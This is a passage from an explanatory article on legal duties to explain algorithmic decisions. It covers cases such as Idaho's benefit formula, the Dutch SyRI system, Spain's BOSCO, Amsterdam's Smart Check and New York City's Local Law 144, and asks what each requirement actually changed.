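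By November 2025, more than nine years after the court found Idaho's formula deficient, the state still hadn't introduced a fair new system, according to the ACLU, and the court had appointed a special master to speed up the work. The duty to explain had quickly stopped the old formula from cutting budgets, but neither that duty nor the ban on arbitrary decisions had produced a working replacement.

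### A secret risk model and two requests for code

The Dutch government took secrecy further with SyRI, a system that combined data from different agencies to flag people for possible benefit, tax or employment fraud. When civil society groups sued, the state would not disclose the risk model, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

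The court found that neither judges nor the people affected could check whether SyRI discriminated, and it made no finding that it did. The right to private life is a substantive rule, since the state may interfere with it only when necessary and proportionate. Because the state kept SyRI's workings secret, it could not show that the system met that standard. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended without anyone outside the government learning how it chose people.

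In Spain, software called BOSCO checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a group that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was refusing some people who qualified, and asked for its source code. Lower courts denied the request, partly to protect intellectual property and security, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Civio should have access.

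Civio had found the fault without the code, by comparing the software's answers with the published conditions for the discount. It could do this because BOSCO is supposed to apply criteria already set out in law. A wrong refusal breaches those criteria, and the code could show where the error occurs. With a credit model, there is often no published correct answer to compare with the model's output, so reading the code would be less useful. The Supreme Court's ruling gave Civio access to the code but did not change who is entitled to the discount.

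In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained code for older versions of a risk score that the family benefits agency uses to choose whom to check. The code, which the group published in 2023, showed that being unemployed or having a low income raised a person's score. In 2024, 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring, relying on data protection and discrimination law.

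Disclosing old code provides weak evidence about the current system and makes later changes hard to interpret. If the agency drops a factor, it may be responding to the publicity, preparing for a court case or retraining the model on newer data.

### A readable model that still failed

Amsterdam did nearly everything that supporters of interpretable models recommend. Its Smart Check system, which selected welfare applications for investigation, used an explainable boosting machine. This model adds up separate effects for each characteristic, and sometimes for pairs of characteristics, so people can plot and read every part of the score. The city left out obvious demographic factors such as gender and nationality, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients.

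MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project and published their findings in 2025. An early version of the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, and the city reweighted the training data to correct this. But in a 2023 trial on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers, and Amsterdam dropped it.

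The city could read the model, but it had to investigate applications and compare how often the model had wrongly flagged men and women to find this problem. Suppose a model adds risk points for irregular income. That may look reasonable, and the plot for income will be accurate, but the plot doesn't show whether most of the honest people with irregular incomes are women.

Interpretability did help in other ways. City staff could see what the model had learned about each characteristic and question it before the pilot, and caseworkers could see why it had selected an application. The project's openness also let outsiders examine the design and argue about it. But Amsterdam stopped, without a court order, because it had decided in advance to test the model's fairness and accuracy and was willing to act on a bad result.

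### New York City's audit and notice law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers to choose candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

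The audit required by Local Law 144 compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The employer must publish that ratio, but the law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can report 0.5 and keep using the software. Ordinary discrimination law might still prohibit this, and the published ratio would be useful evidence for a rejected candidate.

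In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers that published nothing may still have complied with the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs did not influence decisions enough to count. The law leaves that judgement to the employer, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

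The city did little to find out. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Staff on the city's information line misdirected three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

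Route (b) depends on somebody reacting. A candidate who never sees a notice has little reason to complain, and an agency that waits for complaints then has little reason to investigate. An employer that expected this could leave its software unchanged, whatever an audit would have shown. The low numbers are therefore evidence of how little this law was enforced, not of how employers would respond if the city checked them and candidates read the results.

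### What changed, and which rule required it

| Case | Explanation demanded | What it revealed | What changed | Rule behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Information about automated decisions | That software deactivated drivers, which Uber partly disputes | Uber says it has human review; date unclear | Mainly the ban on solely automated decisions |
| Houston | Data and method behind teachers' scores | Nothing; SAS kept its method secret | No dismissals based on scores that teachers can't check | The duty to give reasons that people can check |
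| Idaho | Reasons for cuts, and the formula | Bad data, no regular testing, inadequate budgets | Cuts stopped; no fair new system by November 2025, according to the ACLU | First the duty to explain, then the ban on arbitrary decisions |
| SyRI | The risk model | Nothing; the state kept it secret | The system ended | The right to private life, which the state could not show it had respected |
| BOSCO | Source code | Civio found wrong refusals without it | Civio won access to the code | A right of access; the law already fixed who qualified |
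| Smart Check | None by a court; the city chose a readable model | How each factor counted, but not the bias in the pilot | The city dropped the model | The city's own tests |
| Local Law 144 | Bias audits and notices | Very little; few employers published | No documented change in hiring software | None; the law sets no minimum result |

In Houston and Idaho, and to some extent with SyRI, the duty to explain was effective because the government could not keep using the system against people without explaining it. Most explanation requirements for private companies don't impose this restriction. A US lender that sends a vague refusal letter may have to pay damages or a penalty, but the refusal normally stands while the applicant disputes it.

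These cases are a poor guide to how often explanation requirements change decisions, because each one needed somebody to notice a problem, find a lawyer or campaign group and keep going for years. Stewart's much larger collection of 168 legal cases has the same selection bias. Court records would not include a company that quietly dropped a factor to avoid naming it, or one that kept a bad factor and was never challenged.

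Suppose a new duty to explain applies to 1,000 lenders. Ten end up in court, and eight of those change their models. The court records would look the same whether 200 of the other 990 dropped a factor before anyone complained or none did. But the duty would have affected 208 lenders, or about 21 per cent, in the first case and eight, or less than 1 per cent, in the second.

Wright and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting from a list of employers instead of a list of complaints. But they could see only what employers had published. To measure changes in decisions, researchers would need to choose lenders or employers in the same way, before any dispute, and get access to their systems.
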